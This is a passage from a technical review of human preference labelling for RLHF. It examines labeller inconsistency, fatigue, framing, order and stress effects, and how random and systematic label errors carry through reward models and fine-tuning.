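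In repeat studies of other labelling tasks, people's agreement with their own earlier labels ranges from almost perfect to barely above chance. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one specialist who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents in several rounds. The documents are full of stock phrases, so the specialist met the same words again weeks or months later, and made the same grammatical decisions in 99% to 100% of cases. The task has detailed rules and, according to the paper, consistency is easiest on repeated phrases, so the figure is an upper limit even for that project.

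*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes the other extreme. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven roles in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". She did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Shvets measured her consistency with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their roles. The expert had designed the seven categories herself, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. With only one reader, the study is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that someone can be fairly consistent on one part of a task and very inconsistent on another.

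No single reliability figure therefore applies to all labelling. Preference labelling has fewer rules than labelling Latin grammar, and usually offers two possible answers instead of seven. Researchers need to measure its repeat rate separately, preferably for each kind of question in the dataset, such as coding or personal advice.

### What pushes the figure up or down

A labeller who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which raises agreement without making her preference steadier. Suppose participants in the memory study remembered and deliberately repeated one answer in five. The remaining answers would have to match only 60% of the time to produce an overall agreement rate of 68%, and p would fall from 0.80 to 0.72.

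Researchers reduce this risk with long intervals or with many similar items. Wells did both. His participants said they had forgotten nearly all the cards' positions, and one was certain that new cards had been added to the pack. Wells would also have expected their orderings to become steadily more consistent from week to week if memories were accumulating, but they didn't.

None of Clayton and colleagues' 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repeated choice, but the follow-up question asked how they had reasoned and whether they had second thoughts, so some may have recognised the choice without mentioning it. A table of a candidate's features is also easy to forget, and people might better remember a chatbot's answer to a question about their own life, even after three days.

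Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. If the usual choice had reversed on one pair in ten between the two sessions, an observed agreement of 68% would correspond to about 72.5% with unchanged preferences, and p would be 0.84. Labellers may also change because they have learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled persuasion techniques in dialogues, rather than preferences. Each labelled 30 texts, spent two weeks on another 174 or so, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. The second time, psychologists and communication experts listed 3.3 possible consequences of the persuasion per text, up from 2.3, and labellers as a whole worked faster. In a retest, many of these changes would count as inconsistency, although they probably made the labels better.

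The memory study's 68% may be too high for preference datasets in general because of its choice of pairs. A language model examined 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which the stored details made the most substantial difference. Such pairs are probably easier to judge than two near-identical answers. However, when Clayton and colleagues varied how much two housing developments differed, they found no consistent effect on repeat rates, perhaps because an advantage in one feature can offset a disadvantage in another.

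The participants may also have been more consistent than typical labellers. They were judging answers to their own questions, which they presumably cared about more than a paid labeller cares about a stranger's, and the ten who returned may have been more conscientious than the 77 who did not. These effects are all hard to quantify, so the 68% is best treated as a rough first estimate.

### Why most preference datasets can't be checked

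Developers rarely ask the same person to label a pair twice, because a repeat label costs as much as a label on a new pair and appears to add less information. When a dataset has several labels for a pair, they usually come from different people. If the dataset doesn't identify the labellers, an analyst can't tell whether two conflicting labels come from one inconsistent person or from two people who disagree.

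*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing preference labellers some items twice and basing part of their pay on how often their answers match. According to the paper, a committed labeller should rarely contradict herself. Participants in the memory study changed their answer in almost a third of cases, which casts doubt on this. Paying labellers for consistency would also give them a reason to remember their earlier answers.

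Conjoint surveys make it possible to estimate a respondent's consistency without repeating a question. Clayton and colleagues counted how many features differed between each pair of choices a respondent faced. They measured how agreement changed with that number and extended the trend to zero differences, where the two choices would be identical. In all eight studies, the estimate was close to the rate they measured with actual repeats.

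This works because the researchers built every option from a short list of features. Two chatbot responses can differ in many ways, and there is no agreed way to count them. The nearest equivalent in existing data is a person's ratings under similar prompts in PRISM. These ratings have the same weakness, because the responses often differ as well as the prompts.

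## What has been shown to change a labeller's answers

A retest can show that a labeller changed her answer, but not why. The best evidence about causes comes from experiments that assign people to conditions at random, because the groups then differ only in what the experimenter changed. Records of ordinary labelling are weaker evidence, because over the weeks labellers get more tired, more practised and closer to their deadlines at the same time.

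Researchers have run experiments on how preference labels change with the form of the question and with what labellers believe about the system. Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from other labelling tasks, and the idea that stress changes preference labels is still a hypothesis.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Suppose a labeller compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road inland. Both clips end safely. The cliff road is better if the car will drive perfectly after training, but the inland road is better if it will sometimes swerve. Her label may therefore depend on how well she expects the trained car to drive.

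Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed the car driving faster and the other showed it driving more cautiously. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. Before seeing the pairs, one group watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video.

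People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious answers about two times in three. People who had seen no video did not differ significantly from either group.

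This is an experiment on preference labels, but its analysis discarded a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final groups had 46 people each. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. If the crash video changed how confident people felt, that filter could have made the groups less comparable. The video may also have made people think about danger without changing what they expected of the car. Their written comments suggest that the video lowered their opinion of the car's driving, but don't prove that the lower opinion caused the change in labels.

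Dandekar and colleagues also propose a preference model that includes the belief. It scores a clip by adding up the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the car would usually do in the same situation. An action's value includes what happens afterwards, so the labeller has to imagine how the car will go on driving. If π is the driving she imagines and D(A | π) is the total advantage of clip A under it, then

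P(A preferred to B) = σ(α × (D(A | π) − D(B | π)))

where σ is the logistic function and α sets how consistently she picks the clip with the higher total. This resembles the formula for the second view of labels, with her belief as the state.

For example, suppose a risky turn gains 10 points if the car handles it and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a safe turn gains nothing. A labeller who expects the car to succeed 80% of the time values the risky turn at 6 and prefers it. One who expects success 40% of the time values it at −2 and prefers the safe turn.

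The paper proves a limit on the damage a wrong belief can do. Suppose the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, compared with the belief that would produce the best trained car. Her labels can make that action look best only if it is worse than the best one by δ or less, so the car loses at most δ each time it reaches that situation. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, all those visits together count for at most 1/(1 − γ), and the total loss is at most

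δ / (1 − γ)

With δ at 2 and γ at 0.95, the limit is 40. The proof assumes that the labeller makes no random errors, that each clip shows a single action, and that training follows her labels exactly. Ordinary RLHF meets none of these conditions, so the formula explains how a mistaken belief can become harmful but doesn't predict how much harm it would do in a real system.

In a simulation with looser assumptions, an agent crossed a grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a labeller who correctly expected this led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 when the labeller assumed a flawless agent. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the other, where the agent made 10% of its moves at random, assuming a flawless agent led to a higher return, 3.11 against 1.47.

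Labellers may also change their answers because of what they think the answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people often adjust their labels when they believe they are training an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such a label may record what the labeller wants the system to learn, even if she would have chosen the other response.

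### Time on task

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although only two of the three students showed a consistent increase.

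The longer runs could come from labelling on autopilot, as the researchers interpret them, or from a change in the labeller's standards or in the tweets. Run lengths alone aren't enough to tell which, because they also depend on how often a person uses each label. In the finished dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. Someone who used the labels in these proportions, with the tweets in random order, would average runs of 1.6. If she began to call 60% of tweets neutral, 28% negative and 12% positive, the average would rise to 1.8, even if she considered every tweet carefully.

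Other figures in the study make the effect of fatigue hard to isolate. The students got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of the speed-up came before agreement fell. Agreement was much more closely related to how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

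Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and coursework made the students spread later batches over more days. People who reached the same tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together and discussed it, although they couldn't see each other's labels. The correlation has several possible causes, and it was found in three people doing a task other than preference comparison.

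Image labelling gives clearer evidence of changes within a single session, because each image has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. That worker failed four of ten attention checks, but two others whose accuracy also changed passed the checks. The researchers selected these three as examples of drift, so the cases don't show how common it is.

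Judgments of taste may change more from one day to the next than within a session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labelled examples for qualities such as whether they were annoying. Each was shown 80 examples a second time without being told, and they gave the same label 61 and 67 times. The second person labelled two batches on different days. Her rate of "annoying" labels was steady within each batch, but for papers from 2026 it rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second. The items came in random order, so a change in the material probably doesn't explain the rise, but one change in one person could have many causes.

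There is very little evidence on fatigue in preference labelling itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that the "quality" of two-way preference labels declined by 0.08 per hour. The figure comes from five labellers and has no margin of error or clear definition of quality, so we can't use it to judge whether preference labels deteriorate or how quickly.

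### The question and the answer format

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran randomized experiments on how to ask for a preference. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared two short vehicle paths. One path might collect more points while the other made better progress towards the destination. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second question moved answers slightly towards the path with more points (p < 0.05). Asking a third group which path reflected better decision-making produced a small shift in the intended direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

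These results come from nine people per group. The statistical test compared individual labels, although labels from the same person aren't independent. In a variant of the game with random teleportation and ten people per group, neither new wording significantly increased the influence of the standard it was meant to encourage.

Showing people a number had a clearer effect. When the interface displayed each path's points total, people followed that total more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. Displaying how far each path fell short of the best possible decisions likewise made people follow that figure more closely. Both effects were significant at p < 0.01, with 39 to 43 people per group. This supports the earlier concern about Cao and colleagues' volunteers, who saw a score above each clip of a robot arm.

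Small changes to a screen also affect labellers' answers outside preference work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. In a version with a different question order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. Survey research has found that such effects are larger for opinions than for facts, which suggests that preference labels may be vulnerable to them.

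Labellers often give different answers when they score responses than when they compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of chatbot responses. The two methods gave different results for almost 60% of pairs, but in most of these one method produced a tie and the other a winner. They gave opposite winners for only 14% of pairs.

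Even that figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the two methods, scored the same way, is about 63%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because pooling several people's answers reduces noise, but much of the format's apparent effect could come from people disagreeing with each other.

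Whether people scored or compared responses still seemed to affect which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the system trained on comparisons improved its win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points respectively.

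None of this undermines the argument that comparisons are steadier than scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same five experts judged the same paintings by comparing them and by scoring them. Comparisons did better on all four measures of agreement and stability. This result is better evidence for Thurstone's reasoning than tests with simulated labellers.

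### Position and sequence

Labellers seem to have little overall preference for one side of the screen. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data in which responses appeared in random order, and people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. All three language models that judged the same responses favoured the second, and one chose it more than 60% of the time.

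An even split between left and right choices across human labellers could hide individual biases, because labellers who favour the left would offset those who favour the right. Repeating pairs with the sides swapped would reveal these biases. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating translations, does not use this test with people because they might remember the pair, and suggests the problem for future work.

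Position can have a large effect when people have no other basis for choosing. Wu cites a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Choosing between two nearly identical chatbot responses is more like this than choosing between a good answer and a bad one.

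Earlier items can shift a labeller's next judgment toward or away from them. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) describes a study in which people tended to give a neutral face the emotion of the images just before it. But a labeller for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, she gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores.

*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared ratings of emotion in recorded speech when people heard the recordings in random order and in their original context. The ratings differed significantly, and people disagreed slightly more when they heard the context. On the paper's measure, disagreement about how positive the speech was came to 1.14 with context and 1.07 in random order. This adds to the evidence that order affects judgments of single items,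 but it doesn't show how much order affects comparisons, where an effect shared by both items cancels out.

### Mood, stress and distressing material

One labeller interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that their mood, or something they had read that day, could lead them to label a tweet as "non-hate". Another said they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech, but not during other tasks. Such interviews are a good source of hypotheses, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, as the stockings experiment shows.

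Comparing happy and unhappy labellers could also be misleading about how mood affects their answers. *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* reports experiments in which workers did better on creative tasks after researchers put them in a happy mood, but workers who reported already feeling happy did worse. If the same were true of labelling, the correlation between reported mood and labellers' answers would be the opposite of the effect of changing their mood.

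Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base their hypothesis about stress on two ideas from psychology. People often treat their current feelings as information about whatever they are judging, and distress makes people seek closeness and comfort. A labeller under long strain might therefore feel relieved by a reply that offers immediate sympathy, and take this relief as a sign that the reply is better. Each step is plausible, but there is no direct evidence yet from RLHF preference work. Strain has been documented among content moderators, but this doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

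The hypothesis does make predictions that a company could check in its own records:

| What to examine | Would support a stress effect | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices within one session | Labellers increasingly choose comforting replies, even with the same topics, models and guidelines | Choices stay stable, or the trend disappears after allowing for those factors |
| Recent distressing prompts | The shift grows with the share of such prompts | The shift is unrelated to them |
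| Earlier safety work | The shift appears after people move from that work to preference labelling | Their choices match those of people who never did it |
| Dates | A whole team shifts when its distressing workload jumps | The shift coincides with new guidelines or a new model |

Controls matter because work queues are rarely random. If a company saves long conversations about personal crises for the afternoon, labellers may choose more comforting replies then simply because such replies suit those prompts. Randomizing prompt order would largely solve this problem.

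The check would also need roughly 1,600 independent labels from the start of sessions and another 1,600 from the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of comforting replies chosen. That is a small number for a large developer but far more than most of the studies above collected.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest looking for unusually comforting replies from finished models. This is easier for outsiders but much less informative, because a company may have made its model warm on purpose.

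Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated labellers whose mood and fatigue changed over the day, with fatigue set to worsen their performance by 2% or 4%. A program that took mood, fatigue and past accuracy into account when assigning work reduced the number of errors. This shows that such a program can be useful if mood and fatigue affect labels in the assumed way, but it isn't evidence that they affect real labellers that way, because the effect was built into the simulation.

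### Random and shared influences

Tiredness is not the only influence that can act as random error in one project and systematic error in another.

| Influence | Acts more like random error when | Pushes labels the same way when |
|---|---|---|
| Screen position | The interface swaps sides at random | The newer model's response always appears on the right |
| Previous items | Each labeller sees a different random order | Everyone sees the same order |
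| Beliefs about the system | Labellers' mistaken beliefs vary in both directions | Everyone watches the same misleading demonstration |
| Fatigue | Tired people click more carelessly | Tired people favour the shorter response |
| Mood or stress | Its effects vary in direction from person to person | Strained people tend to favour comforting replies |

Labellers on a project normally all see the same question wording and answer format, so any bias these introduce is likely to be shared. Developers can detect it by randomly giving some labellers a different version.

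Labellers' errors can add up even when they are tired or upset at different times. If one gets tired in the morning and another at night, but both favour shorter responses when tired, their combined labels will still be biased towards shorter responses.

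## Whether the errors cancel when labels are pooled and used in training

A labeller who presses the wrong button one time in ten does little lasting harm if her slips have nothing to do with the responses. Suppose response A would win a share p of the labels without slips, and each label flips to the other response with probability e. A keeps a fraction 1 − e of its own labels and gains a fraction e of the labels meant for B, so its observed share is

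(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If each label is flipped with probability e = 0.1, a true share of 70% for A becomes 66%. Flips move the share towards 50%, but not past it as long as e is below one half, so A still gets the majority once there are enough labels.

| Chance of a flip | Observed share for A | Inferred reward gap | Labels needed to detect A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 | (baseline) |
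| 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.32 | 6 times |
| 0.4 | 54% | 0.16 | 25 times |

The last column depends on A's lead over an even split. At e = 0.1, the lead shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by a factor of roughly (20/16)², or about 1.6.

Label flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of e = 0.1, a gap of 1 becomes 0.78 and a gap of 5 becomes 2.14. Every pair keeps its order, yet training can favour the worse style of answering. Suppose one style always gives decent answers, and another gives answers 5 units better a quarter of the time and 1 unit worse the rest of the time. The second style is better by 0.5 units on average, but with the shrunken gaps it looks about 0.05 units worse.

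Anyone who knows e can recover the original 0.7, since (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into the loss. Apart from a constant, this loss is the adjustment that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, when they assumed a 10% chance of a random answer (equivalent to e = 0.05).

Nobody knows e in practice, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune, and they prove that guessing too high does no harm. But the proof assumes that without errors everyone would choose the same response in each pair. If the true split is 70–30 and e is 0.1, a developer who guesses 0.3 will turn the observed 66% into 90%, and the inferred gap will be 2.2 instead of 0.85.

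### A shift that more labels don't remove

Tired labellers who favour shorter responses make errors that lean one way. Let f be the fraction of labels from people in such a state, and d the amount by which the state raises A's chance of winning. The pooled share, a simple case of the average over labeller states, is

(1 − f)p + f(p + d) = p + fd

This formula doesn't depend on the number of labels. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 20% of labels come from labellers in a shifted state, who choose one kind of response, such as the more comforting one, 15 percentage points more often. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47. Collecting ten times as many labels only makes the estimate of 53% more precise. The shift disappears only if other labellers lean the other way by the same amount.

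Fitting a reward model to this pair changes the reward gap by

ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.12

The last stage of training can turn this into a much larger change in what the model writes. How much larger depends on the penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the KL penalty after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

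(original probability) × e^(r/λ)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Dividing this expression for A by the same expression for B gives the odds of A over B, which equal the original odds times e^(gap/λ). An extra 0.12 in the gap therefore multiplies the odds by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1. If the model would otherwise have chosen evenly between the two responses, it now produces the comforting one 77% of the time. With λ at 1, it would have reproduced the labellers' 53–47 split.

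The same arithmetic exaggerates genuine preferences, which limits the damage. Suppose labellers prefer practical advice to comfort by 70 to 30. With λ at 0.1 and even odds to start with, the trained model favours the advice by about 4,800 to 1. The three-point shift towards comfort reduces this to about 1,200 to 1, and random flips at e = 0.1 reduce it to about 760 to 1. No user would notice either change. A systematic shift matters most where labellers would otherwise be nearly indifferent, because there it determines which response the model favours.

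Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their inputs illustrative and say these inputs still need empirical validation. The derivation also assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly and that training reaches the ideal solution. In practice, a reward model has to fit many pairs at once, and training may stop well short of that solution.

There is better evidence that reward models pick up and exaggerate shared tendencies in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses that isolated one suspect feature at a time, such as length. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the models had learned to favour these features (a correlation of +0.36 with their choices), though people slightly disliked them (a correlation of −0.12).

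### Labellers who share conditions

Labellers who share a vendor, a supervisor and a timetable may make the same errors at the same time. This leaves the average shift at fd but makes it harder to see. Survey statisticians describe the loss of precision with the design effect. For groups of n people whose answers correlate at ρ,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labellers by the design effect gives the number of independent labellers who would provide the same precision. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 labellers who give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labellers provide the same precision as about 48 independent ones.

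On an evenly split question, 1,000 independent labels have a standard error of 1.6 points, so a three-point shift would be barely detectable. With 48 labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the same shift would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

Hiring more people for the same five groups barely helps. If each group doubles to 400, the 2,000 labellers count as 49 independent ones, and that number cannot exceed 50 however large the groups become. Spreading the original 1,000 over a hundred groups of ten would make them count as 526, if the correlation within groups stayed the same.

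The correlation of 0.1 is also illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among RLHF labellers, although surveys have found substantial correlations within groups on attitudes and sensitive topics.

### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for systematic leanings in PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings by 100 people. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured the variance of each person's ratings within each theme. Because some people use more of the scale than others, they divided this variance by the variance expected in random batches of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within a theme as across prompts picked at random.

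People with below-median ratios rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than people with above-median ratios. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise and that more inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively.

They also simulated small panels, drawing five raters at a time and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would probably flip whichever half they kept, so a comparison with random halves would have been useful.

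People near the top of the scale may have less room to vary. The standard deviation can be as high as 50 for ratings that average 50, but only 30 for ratings that average 90. Dividing by each person's own variance deals with the simplest version of this problem, because someone who rates everything between 85 and 100 also has little variance in random batches. This correction doesn't help if the ceiling affects some themes more than others.

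Suppose one rater gives five violent prompts 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95, and five mild ones 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45. A stricter rater sees the same differences between prompts but adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100, so she gives the violent prompts 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100. Suppose we measure consistency by dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance of all her scores, so that a lower ratio looks more consistent. On the violent prompts, the ratio is 0.07 for the strict rater and 0.27 for the first, although neither has contradicted herself. On the mild prompts, it is 0.42 for the strict rater and 0.27 for the first. A dataset made up mostly of harmful requests would therefore make strict raters look more consistent.

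Careless clicking could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random on the scale averages 50 and has a ratio near 1. If careful raters average 65, the random clicker will look both inconsistent and permissive, though their clicks favour neither end of the scale. In a two-way comparison, random clicks would only pull the result towards an even split.

The ratio also treats any difference between prompts on one theme as inconsistency. A person might give 20 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods. That distinction is sensible, but it raises her ratio. Someone who gives 100 to everything about self-harm gets a low ratio and a high average. The 13-point difference is therefore weak evidence that unstable labels tend to be more permissive. It would be much more informative to have people rate the same prompts twice, using prompts that most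 people rate near the middle of the scale.

### Experiments that add errors to the labels

Papers on correcting label errors often put the error rate in real preference datasets at 20% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and argues that the rate is higher for complex or ambiguous prompts. These estimates may count a lot of ordinary disagreement as error. Wu notes that researchers and labellers agreed only 63% of the time on HH-RLHF.

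Experimenters can get around this uncertainty by adding errors themselves. Wang and colleagues flipped an extra 20% or 40% of labels at random in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They had a language model write 20 responses to a prompt, used a reward model trained on these labels to pick the best, and compared that pick with the language model's default response. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. GPT-5 judged the results. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the starting model.

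| Method and model | Dataset | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | HH-RLHF | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
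| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

With the Llama reward models, an extra 20% of flips lowered performance by only two or three points. The smaller Qwen models dropped five to eight points, and with 40% of labels flipped on HH-RLHF, the reward model's picks were worse than the default responses. In theory, random flips below 50% preserve the order of every pair, but they also shrink the differences within pairs. Detecting those smaller differences takes more labels, and this experiment added none.

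Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped and found that accuracy, the usual measure of quality, misses much of the damage. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the label, and swapping 10% of labels reduced it by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion. The flip formula predicts that swapping labels affects the reward gap more than the ranking.

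With half the labels swapped, they contain no information about which response is better, but the smaller reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The models, including the one trained with half the labels swapped, gave their picks higher scores when they had more responses to choose from. But a reward model trained on the original labels rated the half-swapped model's picks no better than random ones. The model trained on the original labels learned whatever errors they contained, so it can detect only the damage from the added swaps.

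Errors concentrated on particular pairs can do more harm than the same number spread at random. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller reward model reversed its original preference on 40% of pairs. Swapping half of all labels at random gave 44%, and swapping the 30% with the largest gaps gave 23%. This is a harsh test because it reversed every label in the chosen group, which makes e equal to 1 in the flip formula and completely reverses the order of those pairs. A labeller who can't decide between two similar responses would guess, and be right about half the time.

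In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made label flips depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the responses. On HH_Golden, where preferred and rejected responses are very easy to tell apart, flipping 10% of labels reduced a small DPO-trained model's accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5% and its win rate against the starting model from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of labels flipped but was back at 64% with 40% flipped, even though accuracy had dropped to 52%.

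Xu and colleagues tested a correction that estimated the chance that a pair's label was flipped from the lengths of its responses. It kept accuracy above 98% on HH_Golden at every flip rate. But they had generated the flips with the same type of formula, which gave the correction an advantage it might not have with real labellers.

In simulated robotics, where a program plays the labeller, errors that depend on the clips have mixed effects. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a walking figure, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. These are two of the three sets of results with 40% of labels wrong:

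| Where the errors fall | Cheetah's score | Walking figure's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 309 | 120 |
| Mostly on clips with similar movements | 270 | 360 |
| On pairs that the reward model is least sure about | 2 | 113 |

Scores varied a lot between the five runs of each test. Li and colleagues found that, at an error rate of 10%, errors tied to features did more harm than uniform errors in 83% of cases across the three tasks.

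They also report that RIME, a method designed to detect wrong labels, usually did not come first when compared with three methods that lack such a filter. It missed first place in 94% of comparisons on the cheetah task, 63% on the walking figure and 56% on the four-legged robot. But an average method among four would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than average on the cheetah task and better than average on the other two.

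One experiment with a language model as labeller shows why the error rate is a poor guide to how much label errors harm training. On a pole-balancing task, a small model that could read images chose wrongly in 46% of comparisons, which is close to guessing. A program trained on its labels scored −201, where higher is better, while one trained on labels with the same rate of uniform errors scored −2,237. Most of the language model's mistakes involved similar images, where a wrong choice does little harm.

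Wu's finding that errors on close pairs do the most harm may not conflict with this, because Wu selected pairs by reward gap, and two responses can have similar scores without being similar. The reward model may be unsure about a pair because it hasn't yet learned what separates the two responses, and a wrong label then teaches it to score the worse one higher.

### The case that existing pipelines work well enough

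One reply to these concerns is that minor inconsistencies average out in large datasets and do not affect the finished model. Wang and colleagues found modest losses with the larger model, which supports this. Wu cites earlier evidence that reward models tolerate random flips if fewer than 30–40% of labels are flipped. Both findings concern random flips, though, not systematic errors. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection and concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves reward models.

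A reward model's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the label errors have cancelled, because accuracy can stay high even after the gaps between rewards have shrunk a lot. Test labels from the same workforce also have the same bias as the training labels, as with the two labellers who always chose the longer tax answer.

Correcting for label errors has improved trained models, which would not be expected if the errors were harmless. On UltraFeedback, without any artificially flipped labels, the best version of Wang and colleagues' correction raised one reward model's win rate from 54% to 65% and another's from 69% to 73%. *CleanRM* (2026) tested corrections through the full reinforcement learning stage, where two existing methods raised Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench from 0.665 to 0.705 and 0.727. These results show that the treatment of label errors affects the finished model, but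 the corrections also change how training weights each pair, so the gains don't measure how many errors the labels contained.

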